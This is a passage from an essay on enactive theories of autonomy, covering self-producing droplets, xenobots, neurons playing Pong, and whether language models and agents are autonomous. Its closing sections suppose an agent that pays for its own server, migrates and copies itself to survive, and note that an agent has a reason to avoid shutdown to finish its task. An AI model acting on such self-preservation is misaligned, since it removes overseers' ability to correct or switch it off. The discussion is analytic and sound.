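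The droplets now have more skin but no more water. For spherical droplets with a total water volume V and a total surface area A, the radius is

r = 3V/A

If each soap molecule covers a fixed area, doubling the soap doubles the total surface area A and halves the droplet radius r. A droplet of half the radius holds an eighth of the water, so there must be eight times as many droplets. Making more soap therefore causes the droplets to divide, and the larger total surface captures the oily compound faster. This continues until the compound or the lithium hydroxide runs out.

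These droplets produce their own boundary from real molecules, but they don't produce the lithium hydroxide that drives the reaction, much as the "cell" in Maturana and Varela's 1974 computer model could not replace its catalyst. Luisi's group later worked with vesicles, which, like cells, have a double-layered membrane with water on both sides. In 2001 Zepik, Blöchliger and Luisi combined a reaction that made the vesicles' material with another that destroyed it. Depending on the two rates, the amount of material could grow, shrink or stay steady for a time. To keep it steady, however, the experimenters had to balance the rates themselves, so the vesicles weren't regulating themselves the way an animal regulates its temperature.

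Damiano and colleagues propose building on this work by using networks of chemical reactions, or "wetware", to make simple cognitive agents, which they think could eventually control soft or microscopic robots. Their paper sets out a programme and reports no new experiments. To count as a success, a system would have to adapt to a disturbance by reorganising its own reactions to keep itself going, rather than merely be changed by it. For example, a membrane might become stiffer as it takes up a certain compound, and the stiffness might then stop it taking up more.

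By this standard, nobody yet knows whether Luisi's droplets have any cognition. Damiano and colleagues say someone would have to disturb the droplets, perhaps by changing the length of the oily molecules or adding the molecules in pulses, and see whether the droplets compensate.

Because complete self-production is so difficult, Damiano and colleagues suggest starting with an "auxiliary network" that supplies energy and materials while they study regulation in the rest of the system. They admit that this compromise could restrict the autonomy they are trying to create. It would also weaken the main advantage of chemistry over simulation, because the auxiliary network would do roughly what mains electricity does for a simulated cell.

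Chemists have had some success in combining self-production with movement. *Acceleration of lipid reproduction by emergence of microscopic motion* (2021) describes a lipid that helps make more of itself by bringing its ingredients together. The lipid also sets nearby oil droplets moving, and this movement speeds up lipid production. Harrison and colleagues use active matter like this to support MR 2.0, but a reaction that speeds itself up has no way to slow down when its ingredients run low.

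### Xenobots

Living cells already regulate themselves. In 2020 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Joshua Bongard used them to make the first xenobots. An evolutionary algorithm tested many arrangements of simulated blocks, some passive and some able to contract. The researchers then built promising designs by hand, using skin and heart-muscle cells from embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. The xenobots were less than a millimetre wide and lived for about a week on the yolk inside their cells. Some crept across a dish as their muscle cells contracted.

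A later version had no muscle and swam with cilia, tiny beating hairs on its surface. Blackiston and colleagues reported in 2021 that when they cut such xenobots through half their thickness, most of the wound closed within five minutes. They also gave some xenobots a protein that changes from green to red under blue light, and described this as a form of memory. The researchers could tell from the colour whether a xenobot had been in the light, but the colour did not affect its behaviour.

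Later that year, Kriegman and colleagues made the most widely reported claim, that xenobots could reproduce. The team put twelve in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog cells. As the xenobots swam, they pushed the cells into piles, and piles of at least fifty cells could grow into new swimmers. Ordinary round xenobots produced at most two generations, but an algorithm found a shape resembling Pac-Man that produced up to four.

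The parents reproduced only in a qualified sense. They did not make the cells, and the process stopped when the piles became too small. They were therefore like Truss Link robots assembling ready-made modules, except that each of their modules was a living cell that could feed on its yolk, stick to its neighbours and repair itself.

Damiano and colleagues point out that xenobots inherit their abilities from evolution. Embryologists have long known that pieces of very young frog embryos can turn into balls of skin with cilia. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cognition spaces* that it is also hard to say where a xenobot ends, because the system that explores new designs includes the experimenters and their software as well as the frog cells. Xenobots show that cells can do new things in a body that evolution never produced, but much of what xenobots do is ordinary frog biology,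 and none of these experiments showed that a xenobot had learned anything.

### Neurons that played Pong

In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs claimed to have shown learning in DishBrain, a system of about 800,000 living neurons on a chip covered with electrodes. Some cultures came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells.

The neurons played a simplified version of the video game Pong, with one paddle and no opponent. The ball's height determined which of eight electrodes stimulated the culture, and the pulses sped up from 4 to 40 per second as the ball got closer. Activity in other parts of the culture moved the paddle up or down. The neurons received a tenth of a second of regular pulses when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of irregular pulses when it missed.

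The idea came from the free energy principle. If neurons act to make their input more predictable, they should change their activity until they miss less often. Over a 20-minute session, rallies were longer on average after the first five minutes than during them. Neither cultures without feedback nor a simulated paddle that moved at random improved in this way. But the effect was small, and most rallies lasted only one or two hits. Kagan and colleagues also found no reliable learning from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start over in each session.

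The result can be explained without the free energy principle. Irregular pulses might disrupt the pattern of activity that led to a miss, while patterns that led to a hit were left alone. Ashby's homeostat found its settings in much the same way. Such a process would still be a kind of learning, but it would not require the neurons to predict anything.

The paper's title said that the neurons "exhibit sentience", and this wording drew more criticism than the data. Kagan and colleagues meant only that the cultures responded to sensory input through adaptive internal processes. In 2023 Fuat Balcı and a large group of neuroscientists replied in the same journal that the evidence supported neither "sentience" nor "intelligence". They were right at least about sentience in the usual sense of the word, though even the homeostat might be sentient by Kagan and colleagues' definition.

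Work with cultured neurons has continued:

- In 2025 Moein Khajehnejad, Kagan and colleagues compared DishBrain cultures with three standard machine-learning algorithms. The cultures did better when the algorithms could practise only as much as a culture does in a session. But such algorithms normally practise far longer, and can then play Pong extremely well.
- Cortical Labs began selling a machine called the CL1 in the same year, for about $35,000. It keeps neurons alive for up to six months by controlling their temperature, nutrients and gases.
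- Ash Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, reported in 2026 that clumps of mouse brain tissue had learned to balance a virtual pole on a moving cart. A program chose which neurons to stimulate after a poor attempt, based on what had helped before. With this coaching, the tissue reached the researchers' standard in nearly half of the training periods, compared with fewer than one in twenty when the stimulation was random. The improvement disappeared after a rest of less than an hour.
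- Also in 2026, Cortical Labs showed about 200,000 human neurons playing the video game Doom, roughly as well as a beginner. A conventional learning program helped to translate between the game and the cells, so it is hard to say how much the neurons themselves had learned.

The Santa Cruz experiment is the strongest evidence of learning among these, because random stimulation was a good control for the general effects of stimulation. But a program decided what to teach the tissue and when.

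### Did it matter that the cells were alive?

In 2024 Vincent Strong, William Holderbaum and Yoshikatsu Hayashi connected a soft, water-filled gel to Pong in place of neurons. Electrodes stimulated the gel according to the ball's position, and the currents through the gel controlled the paddle. The gel's accuracy improved by up to 10% with practice, although it received no signal for a hit or a miss. Electric fields move charged particles through the gel, and the particles drift back slowly, so the gel's response depends on where the ball has been.

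The gel was therefore not trying to hit the ball in any sense. Its score still went up, so a rising score in Pong is weak evidence of a goal. DishBrain's controls are better evidence because they show that the feedback made a difference, whereas the gel received no feedback.

Non-living materials can also form simple associations. In 2019 Hang Zhang and colleagues in Finland made a gel that melted when they heated it but not when they shone a light on it. After they applied heat and light together, light alone melted it. The combination had made gold particles in the gel link up into chains, which absorbed the light and turned it into heat. This resembles Pavlov's dogs learning to salivate at a signal for food. But the chemists designed the gel to form that one association, whereas neurons can form many that nobody planned.

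Solé and colleagues place xenobots, organoids and neurons on a chip on one map of simple forms of cognition, but the positions are only relative and don't measure how much any of them can do. The experiments suggest that being alive matters in different ways to different abilities. Xenobots heal because their cells are alive, and no droplet or bead tree can yet make the range of materials that a cell uses to repair itself. Neurons have to be alive to fire and change their connections, but this doesn't mean that only living things could learn Pong.

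A DishBrain culture received the same nutrients whether it hit the ball or missed it, so it did not learn in order to stay alive. Each neuron maintained itself, but its activity in the game did not help it do so. Researchers could test whether this matters by making one culture's glucose supply depend on its score and comparing it with a second culture that received the same amounts of glucose regardless of how it played.

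## Do present AI systems meet any of these conditions?

The DishBrain cultures received nutrients no matter how badly they played Pong. Similarly, a data centre supplies a language model with electricity whether the model's last answer was good or bad.

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation uses billions of numbers called parameters, which engineers set during training by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the model's prediction errors. In ordinary use, the parameters stay fixed.

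### Language models that answer prompts

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these models as functions that are "memory-less between calls". If a user mentions her name and asks for it ten minutes later, the model has not changed in the meantime, so the chat program sends it the whole conversation again, including the name.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, ask whether such a system is an agent. They use three conditions that Xabier Barandiaran and other colleagues proposed in 2009:

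- **Individuality:** the system produces itself, or at least sustains itself, as something distinct from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** it has standards of success and failure that come from what it needs to continue.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** it is the main source of its interaction with its surroundings, and regulates that interaction by its own standards.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. They are close to Froese and Ziemke's requirements, except that a self-sustaining network of habits can take the place of a metabolism.

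Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model fails the test of individuality because its own activity neither produces nor affects it. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text, the parameters or the hardware, and the hardware works the same way whatever it processes. The model fails the test of normativity because nothing in it is at risk and engineers chose the error measure that sets its standards. It partly meets the condition of asymmetry. A prompt has to start it, but each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so it influences its own course.

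They add that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone asks. This is no longer safe to assume. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had begun to stop and re-check its steps partway through a problem, after training that rewarded correct final answers. But engineers still decided what counted as correct, so the conclusion about norms holds.

Barandiaran and Almendros think a language model is more than a statistical device, though not an autonomous agent. They call it an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks". An automaton carries out complicated operations without supervision but does not define its own identity or norms. A language model can hold a conversation because its training text reflects the purposes of the people who wrote it. Its output therefore has the structure of purposeful speech, although on their account the purpose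 is not the model's own.

They also emphasise how much the automaton depends on the care of people, including poorly paid workers who sort its training data and correct its output. One could count these people as part of the system, as an extended functionalist counts pencil and paper. This larger system would maintain itself fairly well, but only because the people in it did the maintenance.

### Agents that use tools and keep notes

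Developers turn a language model into an "agent" by running it in a loop. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) describes how the agent observes its surroundings, chooses a step, uses a tool such as a web browser, receives the result and starts again. An agent asked to find a fault in a program might spend hours editing files and running tests.

The agent's actions now affect what it will observe, which is an important part of embodied accounts. But the agent and its environment mostly take turns. The model usually does nothing while a test runs, and if the computer ran at half speed, the agent would typically produce the same edits later. The coupling is therefore looser than in Beer's circle-catching agent, whose neurons keep changing as the object falls.

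Memory makes a bigger difference. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that works on the same code all week. Without memory, it has to relearn its way around the files every Monday, and it retries the repair that crashed the program on Friday. With even a simple store of notes, it can avoid repeating the mistake. Its history then affects what it does, as in learning, although its parameters stay the same.

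However, most notes stay on the disk whether or not the agent uses them. MemoryBank, which Wanjun Zhong and colleagues described in 2023, is an interesting exception. It gives each memory a retention value,

R = e^(−t/S)

where t is the time since the model last recalled the memory and S is its strength. S starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each recall, which also resets t to zero. If time is in days, a memory that the model has never recalled falls to about 5% after three days. One that it has recalled twice is still at about 37% three days after the second recall.

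In MemoryBank, memories that go unused can fade, much as unused patterns of movement do in Egbert and Barandiaran's model of habits. If a memory led an agent to act in ways that made it recall the memory again, the memory and the behaviour would sustain each other. In MemoryBank, though, what the user talks about largely determines which memories are recalled. The fading is also optional in both MemoryBank and the model of habits.

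### Robots with learned controllers

Engineers have also trained models that control robots using camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the apple". These robots have the sensorimotor loop that a chatbot lacks, since moving the arm changes the camera's images. Barandiaran and Almendros think these robots bring AI much closer to embodied accounts of mind.

But one part of such a robot can survive the destruction of another. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, is an extreme case. Its largest version ran in the cloud and sent the robot one to three commands per second over a network, so a fall down the stairs would not have harmed the controller. Some newer models run on the robot itself, so an accident could destroy that copy, but the developer would still have others.

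The table compares these systems with a bacterium.

| System | What it interacts with | What decays if its activity stops | Who supplies the goals | Who maintains the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model answering prompts | The text of a conversation | Nothing in the model | Engineers, through training, and the user | Data-centre staff |
| Agent with tools and memory | Files, websites and other programs, mostly in turns | Usually nothing, though unused memories fade in some designs | Engineers and the user, though the agent sets itself subtasks | Data-centre staff |
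| Robot with a learned controller | Physical objects, through movement | None of its learned skills | Engineers and whoever gives the instruction | Technicians, though some robots recharge themselves |
| Bacterium | Chemicals in its surroundings | Its enzymes and membrane, and so the whole cell | On the enactive account, its own need to continue | The bacterium |

### Jaeger on imitated agency

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that no improvement to present AI systems would make them agents. He would replace "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry" and "AI agent" with "algorithm". A self-driving car chooses its route and speed, but it always acts on behalf of the person or organisation that supplied its objective.

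Jaeger thinks that making a model larger cannot remove the difference between it and an organism, because extra parameters make it more complex only in the sense that its calculation is longer and harder to predict. An organism is complex in a different sense, because its parts build the conditions under which they operate. The enzymes that read a cell's genes, for example, are products of that reading, and they must also fold into the right shape in a fluid that the whole cell regulates. A computer program does not build the processor it runs on. Jaeger adds that putting the program in a robot doesn't change this. Lerchner, and Bishop and Nasuto, similarly say that sensors only supply more symbols.

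Jaeger accepts that a program can reproduce the circular pattern of self-production, but points out that today's AI is not based on it. This seems right and is consistent with the table.

His argument is weaker on what AI systems will be able to do. He lists seven features of general intelligence and thinks algorithms can handle only reasoning, problem solving and learning. The other four are common sense, setting goals, coping with ambiguity, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. He concludes that AI will not surpass people in general intelligence, and predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory. He relies partly on the claim that an algorithm works only with possibilities already in its specification, which the argument from unlistable affordances also assumes.

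Test results cast doubt on these limits. Barandiaran and Almendros report that language models have passed Winogrande and HellaSwag, two tests of common sense that researchers designed to be hard for them. Models also improved quickly at ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring an unstated rule from a few examples, and its designers released a harder version in March 2025. Jaeger could reply that passing a test of common sense is not the same as having it, and that the puzzles are small worlds with fixed rules. But the models improved without having to produce or maintain themselves.

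A high score on puzzles is no evidence that a system maintains itself, and a lack of self-maintenance doesn't seem to lower scores. A bacterium maintains itself extremely well but cannot solve any of the puzzles. An AI agent might work successfully on a task for hours while people supply all of its hardware, power and goals.

### Rafiee and Sutton on enactive AI

Some AI researchers think enactive ideas would also make machines more capable. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) recommend four such ideas: learning from experience, treating perception and action as inseparable, autonomy, and embodiment. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from a numerical reward.

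They illustrate the second idea with a traffic light example from Mariel Goddu and colleagues. A system that has watched many videos of traffic lights can predict the next colour. When a light breaks, this training gives it no way to respond, because it has learned what usually happens and not how to change it. A system that had learned by acting could investigate or intervene.

On autonomy, Rafiee and Sutton separate whether a system can judge its own behaviour from where its standards come from. A program that learns from labelled pictures can neither judge its own behaviour nor set its own standards, since somebody else marks every answer. A thermostat-like controller can measure how far it is from its target at any moment. A reinforcement learner can also judge an action by its later effects, so it can learn to give up a chess piece now in order to win later. But in both cases somebody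 else chose the standard. Researchers have reduced this dependence by designing systems that reward themselves for learning something new, but Rafiee and Sutton say that full autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized".

They contrast reinforcement learning with language models, which they describe as imitating human text. That contrast is now less sharp than they suggest, because developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. This training makes little difference to autonomy, since the developers choose those rewards too. Yin and Wu point out that calling something a reward doesn't show that it is connected to what keeps the system going.

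Rafiee and Sutton say that enactive theory usually bases autonomy on self-production, but they do not require self-production of AI. They leave open whether a machine's self-maintenance would concern its battery, its hardware or its learned abilities, and whether a program with tools could count as having a body. That is reasonable in a proposal for better engineering, because a robot could learn to investigate broken traffic lights without making any of its own parts. But robot vacuum cleaners already recharge themselves, so they would have some autonomy if keeping a battery charged were enough.

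### A robot that replaces its own parts

In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel argues that fairly ordinary technology could achieve even self-production. He describes an imaginary robot that he first presented in a blog post, *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025).

The robot runs on solar power and looks for light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart without power. When it detects a fault in its leg, it orders a new part online, checks that the part is genuine and installs it. It has three processors, so it can discard a faulty one and run on the other two until a replacement arrives. Sensors inside its plastic shell detect light coming through cracks. If critics insist on constant renewal, the robot can be placed in an acidic environment that eats away at the shell and fitted with small tubes that keep coating it with lacquer.

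Schwitzgebel considers this robot minimally autopoietic. He answers the objection that it depends on deliveries by pointing out that people also need vitamins they can't make. But most of the production happens in a factory, as with the Truss Link robots, and this robot only installs finished parts or joins a few together. Schwitzgebel concedes that, unlike an organism, it does not produce itself at many levels or constantly make its own parts at the chemical level. This is a large concession, because biological enactivists regard chemical production as the clearest example of self-production.

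One reader of the post objected that the robot only carries out maintenance procedures that an engineer designed, whereas a bacterium makes the membrane it maintains. The point about the membrane is a good one, but the point about design is less convincing, because a bacterium inherited its procedures from its ancestors and did not invent them either. If the robot copied its repair program onto each new processor, it would likewise maintain procedures it had not invented.

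Another reader described an argument that self-production cannot be multiply realisable. A bacterium makes bacterial parts and a robot would make robot parts, so they do not perform the same function. One can reply that both make whatever parts they need, but this raises the problem of grain again, since the broader description may leave out something that matters to having a mind.

Schwitzgebel has another argument that consciousness could arise in different materials. There are about a trillion galaxies in the observable universe, and it would be a strange coincidence if only Earth had conscious beings. Conscious beings elsewhere probably don't share the fine details of our neurobiology, so consciousness can't require those details. This is plausible, but his aliens are presumably alive, so the argument supports variety among conscious living things and leaves open whether a machine that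 was not alive could be conscious.

He also suggests that a desktop computer might already qualify as autopoietic, because it draws power, updates its software and repels viruses. If so, autopoiesis excludes too little for enactivists' purposes. They would do better to reply that the computer's electrical activity does not produce its circuits.

### An agent that pays its own way

A software agent could have something to lose even if it has no robot body. Suppose a programming agent has €60, rents a server for €10 a day and earns €8 a day by fixing other people's code. At this rate, its money would run out in thirty days, and the server company would then delete the only copy of its program and memory. The agent detects that its balance is falling and moves to a server that costs €7 a day, after which it gains €1 a day. It also finds and repairs faults in its own software.

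Parts of this scenario are already realistic. *OpenLife* argues that researchers can now put a language-model agent driven by self-maintenance into the open world, not just a game or other closed environment. It treats releasing the code of live, self-modifying agents as a security risk.

The agent can earn money only while its program runs, the program runs only while the rent is paid, and the agent pays the rent from its earnings. These processes form a closed and precarious network, and the agent regulates its spending before it reaches the limit. It is therefore much like the imaginary foraging robot that lost its program if its battery ran down, except that it needs money instead of sunlight. It also goes a little further than the robot, because it rebuilds part of itself.

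An AI agent that pays for the chips it runs on still lacks constitutive autonomy, because it sustains its identity but did not generate it. The agent can copy the parameters on which everything else depends, but its developers trained them. The chips wear out slowly whatever the agent does, and people replace them. If it stops paying, the same chips will run something else. An agent that retrained its own parameters and ran the factories that made its chips would be a much stronger candidate, and being made of silicon would not count against it.

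It does not have sensorimotor autonomy either, at least as described. Paying rent keeps the whole program running, but doesn't make one way of working support another. It would have a reasonable claim to sensorimotor autonomy if its skills faded without practice, each skill brought in work that exercised the others, and it chose jobs to protect skills that were weakening. A strict enactivist could still object that a programmer had arranged for the skills to fade.

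The agent's precariousness is also easy to remove, because the agent could save a copy of itself to a disk, and the copy would need no money or maintenance for years. Most organisms cannot suspend their lives in this way, although a frozen tardigrade comes close.

Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that language models' lack of real autonomy may be an intended safety feature, since an agent that creates its own norms might revolt. That lack of autonomy is only partly reassuring, because even an agent with no concern for itself has a reason to avoid being switched off if that would stop it from finishing its user's task.
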